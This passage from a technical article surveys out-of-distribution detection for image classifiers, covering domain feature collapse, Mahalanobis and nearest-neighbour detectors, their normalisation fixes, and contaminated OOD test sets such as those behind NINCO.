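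In this research, a domain is a kind of image with a common sensor, style or subject, such as satellite photographs or pictures of food. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each span many domains, so results on them are a poor guide to networks trained on a single domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* tested several single-domain networks, including a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on images of six types of colon tissue. When set to catch 95% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, the Mahalanobis detector also flagged 28% of ordinary tissue images, and the nearest-neighbour detector flagged 27%. For both detectors, the digits were the hardest to detect of eight foreign datasets, harder even than chest X-rays. A nearest-neighbour detector that used features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a wide variety of images, caught the digits with almost no false alarms.

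These percentages are false-alarm rates. The paper calls them "FPR@95" because it counts OOD images as positive, as does the same group's later study. The paper's abstract gives 53% as a result on MNIST, but its detailed results for a detector based on softmax confidence give 38% for MNIST and 53% for the average over all eight foreign datasets.

### The argument that domain information vanishes

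*Domain Feature Collapse* also offers a proof that training on one domain must remove domain information. The proof uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero when the two are independent. The theorem assumes that:

- an image x consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other;
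- all training images come from one domain, and x_y alone determines their class y;
- the network's features z are a fixed function of x and keep all the information in x about y;
- training minimises I(x; z) − β·I(z; y), an objective called the information bottleneck, which rewards information about the class and penalises information about the image.

Because z is a fixed function of x, I(x; z) equals the entropy of z, roughly the number of bits needed to describe it. All features that keep the full class information have the same I(z; y), so training can improve the objective only by lowering the entropy. To identify the class, z needs at least the entropy of the class label, about 2.6 bits for six equally common classes. Any dependence on x_d would raise the entropy above this minimum, so I(x_d; z) = 0.

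The bottleneck objective is the weak point of the argument. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which does not directly penalise extra information, and Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network that classified well while keeping all the information in its input. At the theorem's optimum, the features would carry only the class label, so any two slides of the same tissue type would have identical features. Real networks rarely discard that much information. The theorem also covers only the variation in x_d within the training data. A network could ignore small differences in staining among its slides and still respond to a digit, whose domain features never occurred in training.

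For partial loss, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a label from limited information. Suppose that half of the test images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, and that the features carry 0.1 bits about which half an image belongs to. Any detector that uses these features must then be wrong at least 32% of the time. But a high error rate does not prove that the information is missing because, as the paper acknowledges, the features may contain plenty of domain information that the detector fails to use.

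### Neural collapse and effective rank

A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), describes the loss geometrically, as a milder and more general form of neural collapse.

Kim and Yoon (2026) describe the full pattern in *MahaVar*, which Papyan and colleagues first observed in 2020. Late in training, as the features of each class converge on their mean, the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The weights of the output layer align with the means, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean.

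Equally spaced means for C classes span only C − 1 directions, just as the three corners of a triangle lie in a two-dimensional plane. These directions make up the class subspace. In a fully collapsed network with six classes and 2,048 features, the class subspace has five directions, and the training features don't vary along the other 2,043.

Effective rank measures how many directions the features use in practice. Let λ_1 to λ_d be the variances of all the training features along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, taken around the overall mean instead of the class means. Dividing each variance by the sum of all of them gives shares p_1 to p_d, and

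effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

If three directions have equal variance, each has a share of 1/3 and the effective rank is 3. If the shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.1, although the features still vary in three directions. The features of a fully collapsed network with C equally common classes have an effective rank of C − 1.

### A bound on distance scores

Yang and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour distances of ID and OOD images differ by at most ε + 4τ² under two conditions. The first is that ID and OOD features differ by at most a small amount ε within the class subspace. The second is that, for both groups, the part of the feature vector outside the subspace has a small average squared length, at most τ². The difference between the distances is a Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to shift one group's distances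 to match the distribution of the other's.

The theorem's bound fails in a simple case. Suppose that every ID image falls exactly on its class mean and every OOD image falls 0.1 from a class mean, in a direction outside the class subspace. All the ID distances are then 0 and all the OOD distances are 0.1, so the two distributions differ by 0.1. But with ε = 0 and τ² = 0.01, the theorem allows a difference of only 0.04. An intermediate step in the paper's proof gives a term of order τ instead of τ², which would be consistent with this case.

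The other problem, which matters more for detection, is that a threshold of 0.05 separates the two groups perfectly even though their distances differ so little. Detection depends on the size of the difference relative to the spread of ID distances, and neural collapse shrinks that spread. Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as a diagnostic tool and don't claim they are tight.

They argue that the Mahalanobis distance fails for a similar reason. Dividing by the variance should amplify differences outside the class subspace, but shrinkage adds a constant λ to every variance, which limits the contribution of the outside directions to about τ²/λ at most. Whether this limit is small depends on λ. With τ² = 0.01, it is 0.1 if λ is 0.1 and 100 if λ is 0.0001.

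### How much of the signal survives

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets. They withheld about a third of each dataset's classes to serve as unseen classes, and repeated the experiment with five different choices of withheld classes. The images from other domains included digits, house numbers, textures, scenery, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

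On six of the datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, which the paper classifies as severe collapse. The other two, photographs of waste and of rocks, served as controls. Images of the same class vary so much in these two datasets that the networks kept many more directions. The table gives the false-alarm rates at the threshold that catches 95% of images from other domains.

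| Training images | Training classes | Effective rank | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.7% | 31.5% |
| Satellite photographs | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3% | 14.9% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| Waste (control) | 6 | 79.0 | 14.5% | 31.8% |
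| Rocks (control) | 5 | 307.9 | 46.5% | 60.4% |

Both detectors did worse on rocks, a control dataset, than on five of the six collapsed datasets. If collapse were the main cause of failure, the controls should have the lowest rates. Rocks may be a poor control, though. The network had only about 1,250 training images, fewer than its 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix could not have full rank, and the network classified only 67% of test images correctly. But Mahalanobis false-alarm rates also vary widely among the collapsed datasets, from 4% for kidney tissue to 52% for food, so effective rank alone is a poor predictor of detection.

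The measurements also conflict with the claim that domain information vanishes. If it had vanished completely, the average AUROC on other domains would be 0.5, but it was 0.91 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.87 for the nearest-neighbour detector. Yang and colleagues measured energy outside the class subspace directly. OOD images had more of it on average than ID images in 28 of 30 runs on the collapsed datasets and in all ten runs on the controls.

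Comparing averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, but the results are consistent enough to conclude that training usually weakens the signal without removing it. The Mahalanobis detector had a lower false-alarm rate than the nearest-neighbour detector on all eight datasets. One would expect this if part of the remaining difference lies in directions along which the training data hardly vary, because the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions more weight.

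### What fine-tuning does to a pretrained network

A pretrained network such as DINOv2 starts with features that distinguish many kinds of image. Yang and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned such a network on a single domain, its effective rank fell during training and its false-alarm rate tended to rise. They don't publish a curve of the decline in rank, so the best evidence is a comparison of the network before and after fine-tuning.

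With DINOv2's pretrained weights frozen, a Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95% of images from other domains also wrongly flagged only 1.09% of ID images. After fine-tuning, it wrongly flagged 22.30%. Fine-tuning helped with unseen classes from the same domain, such as a new type of tissue, where the rate fell from 81.21% to 68.30%. The frozen features readily separate tissue slides from satellite photographs but are much worse at separating tissue types. On colon tissue, the frozen detector had to flag every ID image to catch 95% of the unseen types.

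After fine-tuning, the false-alarm rate on other domains varied greatly between datasets. It was below 0.2% for both kinds of tissue, about 5% for satellite photographs and clothing, 29% for waste, 37% for food, 48% for yoga poses and 60% for rocks. The last four datasets are ordinary colour photographs, as are most of the foreign test sets, which may make the domains harder to tell apart. But the frozen network had rates between about 0.1% and 7% on the same four, so its features did distinguish them before fine-tuning.

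### Using a second network to preserve domain information

Yang and colleagues propose teacher-guided training, which uses a frozen DINOv2 as a "teacher" for the network in training, the "student":

1. Run each training image through the teacher and subtract the teacher's average feature vector.
2. Remove the part of the result that lies along the directions separating the teacher's class means. The remainder, or residual, mostly reflects differences between images of the same class, such as texture and style.
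3. Attach a small extra network to the student and train it to predict this residual from the student's features. The total loss is cross-entropy + λ(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the predicted and actual residuals and λ, set to 1 in the main experiments, controls the weight of the second term.
4. After training, discard the teacher and the extra network, and run an ordinary detector on the student's features.

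The student can predict the residual well only if its features record more than the class. The method needs no OOD images and adds no computation after training. But the residuals come only from training images, so they teach the student to record differences among, for example, tissue slides, rather than differences between slides and digits. The method works only if the directions it preserves also respond to images unlike the training data.

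Yang and colleagues report that, for ResNet-50, the average false-alarm rate on other domains fell by 11.61 percentage points with the Mahalanobis detector, from 25.55% to 13.94%, and by 12.87 points with the nearest-neighbour detector. Averaging their results for the individual datasets gives smaller drops of 6.9 and 12.3 points, respectively.

Teacher guidance helped a lot on satellite photographs, where the nearest-neighbour rate fell from 31% to 5%. On yoga poses, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47 but the Mahalanobis rate stayed at about 30%, so a higher effective rank doesn't guarantee better detection. When the student was also a DINOv2, its average Mahalanobis rate improved by less than one point. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the same architecture and starting weights adds little. Unseen classes also remained difficult. Even with teacher guidance, the Mahalanobis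 detector on ResNet-50 wrongly flagged 59% of ID images when set to catch 95% of images from unseen classes.

*Domain Feature Collapse* instead uses the frozen DINOv2 alongside the fine-tuned network. A nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2's features first rejects images from other domains, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A second detector then checks the remaining images using the fine-tuned network's features. When both stages used nearest-neighbour detectors and the fine-tuned network was a ResNet-50, the average false-alarm rate on other domains fell from 25.8% to 2.5% across ten datasets, while the rate for unseen classes barely changed.

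This is a much larger improvement than teacher-guided training achieved, but it requires running a second network on every input. The average excludes rocks, where the combined detector had a rate of 52.5%. Outliers in the training data, including a photograph of a marble countertop, had pushed the threshold so high that the first stage accepted many foreign images. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced the rate to 27.9%.

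### Tighter classes can hurt or help

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested the effect of compact classes more directly with CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each training image's features and the centre of its class. This pushes the network towards neural collapse. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. CIFAR-10 spans many kinds of object, so the experiment concerns compact classes rather than narrow training data.

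The detector used a small network to combine the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the closest class mean and the uncertainty of the softmax output into a single score. Ray trained this network partly on OOD images (5,000 house numbers and some random noise). The tests used other house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and more noise. The average AUROC was lower with CenterLoss (0.9366) than without it (0.9483), although CenterLoss improved classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%.

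This is weak evidence that CenterLoss does harm, because it compares one training run of each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the gap of 0.0117 is not much larger than the normal variation between runs. The single run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five, but Ray did not measure how much that version varies. Ray suggests that tight clusters compress the space between classes and distort the covariance matrix. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also can't show whether the Mahalanobis distance itself became less useful, because the final score combines three measures.

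*Domain Feature Collapse* found a larger effect with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes apart. The average Mahalanobis false-alarm rate on other domains was 34.7%, compared with 16.2% after ordinary training. But the contrastive network was trained from scratch, while the ordinary one started from ImageNet weights, so the lack of pretraining could explain the difference. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also attributes detection failures to neural collapse, specifically failures on images of simple geometric structures.

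Tight feature clusters can also help detection, because a detector can draw a narrow boundary around each class and flag any input that falls outside. *BootOOD* (2025) describes this structure as a useful starting point for detection. Kim and Yoon assume that the class means are all a distance K apart and that every ID input lies within ε of its own class mean, with ε less than K/2. An ID input is then close to one mean and roughly K from the others, so its distances to the class means vary a lot. OOD inputs tend to have more even distances. Adding the variance of these distances to the Mahalanobis score improved detection over earlier Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

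Liu and Qin (2025) also built a detector on this geometry in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. They found that centred ID features lie close to the output layer's weight vectors, and linked neural collapse to the common observation that ID features are longer than OOD features. Their detector uses both properties and performed well across a range of existing networks.

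However, neural collapse describes only where training images land in feature space. Tight clusters help if OOD images land between or beyond them, but an OOD image that lands on a class mean has the same pattern of distances as an ID image. Such overlap seems more likely when the training data come from one domain. In Yang and colleagues' tests on single-domain ResNet-50 networks, Liu and Qin's detector had an average false-alarm rate of 45% on other domains, compared with 26% for the Mahalanobis detector and 35% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

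## When the features differ but the distance does not show it

The three detectors in that comparison used the same features, yet their average false-alarm rates ranged from 26% to 45%. The features must have contained information that the weaker scores did not use well. When novel and familiar inputs have different features but the difference adds too little to the distance, this article calls it an underweighted difference. Unlike with feature collapse, a better scoring method can sometimes fix the problem without retraining.

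In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found such a gap in 19 settings, using measurements of how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it.

### A small difference and a regularised covariance

In the earlier example of near collapse, a faint trace of x2 in a separate feature was enough to detect the novel input with Mahalanobis distance but not with Euclidean distance. Suppose the trace is ten times fainter, so that f(x1, x2) = (x1, 0.0001·x2). In training, x2 still has a standard deviation of 1, and x1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The features of the novel input (3, 1000) are now only a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the first class mean. A nearest-neighbour detector could detect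 it if the features of training inputs were much less than 0.1 apart, but that is hard to achieve in a space with hundreds of features.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is still 1,000,000, because it divides the squared deviation of 0.01 by a variance of 0.00000001. But shrinkage raises such tiny variances. If it adds 0.01 to this one, the squared distance falls to about 1, which is below the 95% threshold of about 4, so the detector accepts the input.

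Shrinkage adds less when there is more training data. The Ledoit-Wolf formula, one of the remedies that Talur and colleagues describe, sets the blend α to minimise the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true covariance. For Gaussian features with the variances above, the ideal α is about 4/(N + 4), where N is the number of training inputs.

| Training inputs | α | Variance added | Squared distance of the novel input |
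|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no shrinkage | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | about 1,000 |
| 46 | 0.08 | 0.01 | about 1 |

The detector still raises the alarm easily with 50,000 inputs but not with 46, even though the formula works as intended. Overestimating a variance by 0.01 adds the same amount to the squared error whether the true variance is 100 or 0.00000001, but in the second case it makes that direction's contribution to the distance about a million times smaller. Real feature spaces need far more data than this example because they have many more variances to estimate.

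Some detectors add a fixed constant instead. Ray divides each feature vector by its length and then adds 0.00001 to every variance so that the matrix has an inverse. Unit-length vectors with 512 features have an average variance of at most 1/512, or about 0.002, per direction, so the constant could easily exceed the variance of directions that hardly vary in training.

To avoid magnifying noise, *ReMaD* keeps only the k directions with the most variance. In the example above, this would delete the second feature and give the novel input a distance of zero.

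### Which directions carry the signal

Whether low-variance directions contain noise or useful information varies between networks and has to be tested. *MaRS* (2026) reports an experiment with tissue slides as ID data and images of cell samples as OOD data. More than 90% of the ID variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Relative to the ID variance, the OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much in the remaining, low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. A detector that suppressed those low-variance directions would lose some of the best evidence that these images are OOD.

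Ren and colleagues found the opposite with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a near-OOD task. The OOD images differed from ID images mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance. A Mahalanobis distance using only the top 76 directions had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.75 for the full distance. Removing the top directions made detection worse.

The difference between near and far inputs may explain part of this disagreement, but the network matters too. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the distance for several vision models using only the first or only the last directions. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, while others needed almost all directions. One vision transformer did best when the detector relied mainly on low-variance directions. A large average difference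 between ID and OOD inputs along many directions did not guarantee a low error rate.

No single amount of shrinkage in the Mahalanobis distance is therefore right for every network. Less shrinkage helps if novelty appears in directions where the training features hardly vary, but it can hurt if they vary a lot in those directions. Balachandran cites a result by Li and colleagues in which shrinking the covariance towards the identity matrix improved detection.

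### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The distance can also underweight a difference because too many other directions contribute to the sum. Ren and colleagues showed this with simulated data with 1,024 features. Two classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the OOD points had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features had the same distribution for every point.

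An OOD point is about eight standard deviations from its nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds 64 to its squared distance. That feature alone would be overwhelming evidence that the point is OOD, but the other features add about 1 each on average, or about 1,023 in total, and this total has a standard deviation of about 45 across points. The extra 64 is not much larger than that variation, and the AUROC was only 0.83.

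Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, dates from 2021:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD_0(z)

MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring their labels. The detector uses the smallest RMD_c over all classes. In the simulation, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical in the 1,023 uninformative features, so subtracting MD_0 from MD_c cancels the random variation there. They differ in the first feature because the overall variance includes the gap between the classes. The AUROC rose to 1 in the simulation, and from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

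The same subtraction can cancel the contribution of the feature in which a far input is most abnormal. In the shrinkage example, the second feature has the same variance within each class as in the whole training set. It therefore adds 1,000,000 to both distances for the novel input (3, 1000), and the two contributions cancel. The input's relative distance is then the same as that of an ordinary input at the class mean, even without shrinkage.

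Without shrinkage, the relative distance always depends on the features only through C − 1 weighted sums, where C is the number of classes. This follows algebraically because the covariance of all the training data equals the covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means. For a ten-class network with 512 features, the score uses only nine such sums. They can separate the training classes, but they may not change much when the camera is broken.

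Ren and colleagues designed the method for near inputs. They note that MD_0 by itself performs well on far tasks such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so subtracting it removes a useful detector of far inputs. Müller and Hein compared both distances on 44 ImageNet models. The relative version reduced the average FPR95 on near data from 62.5% to 58.8%, but raised it on far data from 29.1% to 30.5%. With a ResNet-50, FPR95 on far data almost doubled, from 32% to 61%.

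Fine-tuning also tends to reduce the benefit of the relative distance. With a pretrained BERT language model and no fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported chatbot requests from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Only one of Ren and colleagues' six tests on fine-tuned models, the one on bacterial DNA sequences, showed a gain of more than four points. Janiak and colleagues also found the largest gains in models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

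### High-dimensional effects on nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distances also add up contributions from every feature, so uninformative ones can obscure a real difference there too. Ghosal and colleagues analysed how the number of features, m, affects the gap between the estimated densities of familiar and unfamiliar regions. They proved that the estimated gap is at least the true gap minus an error of order

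(k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2),

where N is the number of stored vectors and k the neighbour used. With N = 50,000 and k = 50, the first term is 0.03 for two features, 0.50 for ten and 0.98 for 342, the number in the DenseNet they used. The theorem gives only a lower limit on the gap, so it shows where the guarantee becomes weak and doesn't prove that detection must fail. Reducing m too far can also shrink the true gap by discarding useful features.

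Subspace Nearest Neighbor tries to solve this by changing how the network is trained. An ordinary classifier computes each class score by adding up all the weighted features, while this one adds up only the largest, a quarter of the total in the main CIFAR-100 experiment. The set of features used can differ for every image and class. After training, an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector runs on the network's features.

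Across six OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 47% to 31%. Choosing a random quarter of the features during training gave 42%, and choosing the least relevant quarter gave 64%, so the choice of features mattered more than their number. With the Mahalanobis distance, the average fell only from 57% to 55%. Because the method retrains the network, the effect of fewer relevant dimensions can't be separated from the effect of other changes in the features.

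### Why a blank image can look typical

The Mahalanobis detector has another weakness because it measures distance to a class mean. Along each direction, the variance is the average squared deviation of the training features from their own class means, so the squared deviation divided by the variance averages 1. Without shrinkage, the squared distances of training inputs to their class means therefore average exactly d, where d is the number of directions.

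A blank image may produce such weak activations that its features are close to zero. Its squared distance to class c is then about μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, and the detector uses the smallest of these values. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the smallest value is 300. If the features of real images are Gaussian, their squared distances are around 1,000, and the threshold that accepts 95% of them is about 1,075. The detector therefore accepts the blank image and scores it as more typical than practically any real image.

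Distance can fail to show that features differ because training features in a high-dimensional space are rarely close to their class mean. Each one deviates a little in many directions, and the deviations add up. The origin can be much closer to the mean than the training features are, even though no training image has features near the origin.

The effect of feature length can be seen by multiplying a novel input's features z by a factor a. The squared distance becomes

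a²·zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2a·μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

If the first product is 1,200, the second is 0 and the third is 300, the squared distance is 1,500 at the original length and the detector flags the input. If the features have half the length but point in the same direction, the squared distance is 600 and the detector accepts the input.

Müller and Hein ran this experiment on SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, with photographs from NINCO, an OOD dataset checked to exclude ImageNet classes. They rescaled only the OOD features. The detector flagged every OOD photograph when they doubled the length of its features, and accepted every one when they halved the length or set the features to zero.

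The same relationship appeared without rescaling. In most of the models tested, images with short feature vectors received small distances whether they were ID or OOD. A second threshold for suspiciously small distances would catch the blank image in the example, but on such a model it would also flag ordinary images with short feature vectors.

Feature length is not a reliable sign of novelty either. OOD photographs often had longer features than ImageNet images, contrary to the common observation that OOD features are shorter. Synthetic images such as plain colours and noise, which are among the easiest inputs for people to reject, tended to have short features.

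### Mahalanobis++

In Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means and covariance, and they do the same to the feature vector of each new input. The detector is otherwise unchanged. This normalization prevents an input from appearing close to the training data merely because its feature vector is short.

Normalisation also made the data fit the detector's assumptions better. If the features of each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the feature vectors within a class would have nearly the same length, but in SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Normalisation lowered this model's score from 0.26 to 0.12 on the scale where 0 means that every class has the same spread.

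Normalisation reduced the average FPR95 across all 44 models and five OOD datasets from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Three models got worse overall. The table gives FPR95 before and after normalisation.

| Model | Near data | Far data | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 62.5% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 23.0% | 42.5% → 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.8% → 46.7% | 22.7% → 13.3% | 41.6% → 26.7% |
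| ResNet-50 | 75.5% → 65.4% | 32.2% → 43.0% | 49.5% → 52.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | 44.6% → 49.0% | 13.0% → 14.5% | 25.7% → 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16 (augreg) | 36.4% → 41.9% | 10.7% → 11.8% | 21.0% → 23.9% |

The two ViT models were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with a recipe called augreg. Their feature lengths already varied little, so they didn't have the problem that normalisation corrects. With normalisation, ResNet-50 improved on near data but became much worse on far data. ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, with its far FPR95 rising from 28% to 33%. A likely reason is that feature length carried useful information in these networks, but the experiments don't establish this.

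Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain Mahalanobis detector failed 5 tests with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2-B and 14 with a ViT pretrained on images and captions. With normalisation, it passed every test for all three models.

These three models give too favourable a picture of normalisation. Across all 39 models, it reduced the number of failures from 354 to 129 out of 663, but 20 models still failed at least one test. ConvNeXt-B's failures fell only from 16 to 15, and DeiT3-B/16's rose from 14 to 15. A version of ConvNeXt-B pretrained on more images had no failures after normalisation. Short features can't explain the remaining failures, because normalisation removes length from the score. In those networks, the synthetic images' features must point in directions that the detector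 scores as familiar.

Janiak and colleagues vary the strength of normalisation by dividing each vector z by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 100 and 25 become vectors of length 10 and 5, which reduces the variation in length without removing it. The best β differed between models and datasets. They chose β using two properties of the ID features: how many directions the data vary along locally, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. This usually worked better than fixing β at 0 or 1, and it needed no OOD examples.

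### Dual-space nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour detectors already normalise length, but they have no equivalent of the Mahalanobis division by variance. High-variance directions can therefore dominate the distance. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* proposes measuring the high- and low-variance directions separately:

1. Scale all training features to length 1 and find their mean and their directions of greatest variance.
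2. Split the space into a principal part, which contains the high-variance directions, and a residual part, which contains the rest. For CIFAR-10 the principal part has nine directions. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it has enough to cover 95% of the variance.
3. Make two versions of each feature vector, one keeping only its principal part and one only its residual part. Add the overall mean back to each and rescale it to length 1.
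4. Find the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in each version.
5. Subtract the average training distance from each result and divide by the standard deviation of the training distances. Average the two standardised scores.

The last step, standardising the two distances before averaging them, gives the residual distance its influence. Suppose training images typically have a principal distance of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a residual distance of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A novel image has a principal distance of 0.3 and a residual distance of 0.05. Its combined Euclidean distance is 0.304, almost the same as the 0.300 of a typical training image. Its standardised distances are 0 and 20, which average 10, so the image stands out clearly.

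The paper tested the method on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with seven OOD datasets including MNIST's handwritten digits. The table also includes the energy score, which uses only the classifier's logits (its raw class scores). All figures are FPR95.

| Detector | MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.3% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
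| Dual-space nearest neighbour | 2.3% | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% | 50.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector accepted every digit, and its AUROC of 0.43 means it ranked digits as more typical than CIFAR-100 images more often than not. The dual-space method nearly solved the problem for the nearest-neighbour detector. But the energy score had already solved it, and even the highest softmax probability had an FPR95 of only 2.8%.

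The logits are weighted sums of the features, so the digits must have differed from CIFAR-100 images in directions that the output layer uses. This complicates the paper's explanation that neural collapse leaves the important difference in the residual directions. The dual-space result suggests that the residual directions also contained a useful signal.

Short feature vectors could also explain much of the pattern. They would give the digits small logits, which the energy score detects, and small Mahalanobis distances, which make the digits look typical. The ordinary nearest-neighbour detector would discard the difference in length. Measuring the lengths of the digits' feature vectors would test this explanation.

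The energy score is not a general substitute, since it accepted 87% of the house numbers. The dual-space method is not always an improvement either. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it reduced the FPR95 on iNaturalist from 62.6% to 47.0%, but raised it from 11.9% to 15.9% on textures and from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool classifiers. The average over seven datasets fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%. ReAct, a logit-based method that caps unusually large activations, had a slightly lower average of 53.6%.

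The paper also simulated faulty sensors by corrupting CIFAR-100 images. The dual-space method reduced the FPR95 for Gaussian noise from 31.5% to 24.0%, but made no difference to zoom blur, where both methods accepted about 69% of the images.

Results on the digits also depended heavily on the network. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector accepted 83.5% of the digits, and the dual-space version accepted 54.9%. With a DenseNet-101 trained on the same images, the ordinary detector accepted only 1.6%, and the dual-space version accepted 5.5%.

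## Testing a detector and finding where the fault lies

The nearest-neighbour score missed most of the handwritten digits on one network but detected nearly all of them on another, so a detector's published error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform on other networks. Anyone relying on a detector needs to test it on the network it will be used with and, if it fails, find out whether the features or the distance is at fault.

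### A test procedure

1. Set the threshold on ID inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector. Keep that threshold for every later test.
2. Test classes that were absent from training but resemble the training classes.
3. Test unrelated natural inputs, such as photographs of scenery for a network that classifies animals.
4. Test blank, noisy and corrupted inputs, including the faults that the system's own equipment could produce.
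5. Report the share of inputs accepted for each group separately, and for each class or fault within a group.
6. For corrupted inputs, which still have a correct label, also measure the network's accuracy on those that the detector accepts.

Reporting each test's results separately matters because an average can hide a total failure on one test. A detector that accepts every black image but makes no errors on sixteen other tests has an average error of only 6%, yet it would miss every covered lens.

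The division between near and far inputs should not depend on the detectors' own results, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead used CLIP, a separate network trained on images paired with captions. They used four measures of how far each OOD dataset lay from the training data in CLIP's features, and a clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. This avoids the circularity, but CLIP's features are also learned and can misplace an image for the same reasons as a detector's. For CIFAR-10, the method put house numbers in the middle group and photographs of places in the far one, which is not how most people would rank them.

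### Test sets that contain familiar objects

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that almost any other collection of photographs will include some of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein) checks 400 random images from each of eleven test sets that researchers had been using as OOD data for ImageNet. It counts the images that show an object from an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases.

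| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy part | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was obvious from the labels. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases the familiar object just happened to be in the picture, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra among the "striped" images in Textures.

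A detector is penalised for correctly accepting a familiar image that the test set labels as out-of-distribution. Suppose a detector rejects every unfamiliar image in Species and accepts 95% of the familiar ones, which make up 57% of the set. Its FPR95 is then 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. These labelling errors also favour weaker networks. A vision transformer shown a photograph of a fruit bat with oranges behind it recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 took the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct.

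In the worst result so far, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 97% of iNaturalist photographs. That test set contained very few familiar objects, so contamination doesn't explain the result.

To get a clean test set, the three researchers built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose 64 classes, more than half of them species from the Species dataset, and checked each against dictionary definitions and biological taxonomies. They then inspected every image, with a vision transformer's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed images that showed even part of an object from one of those classes, images they were unsure about, and images in which the labelled object was missing, such as a photograph of an animal's tracks. This left 5,879 images.

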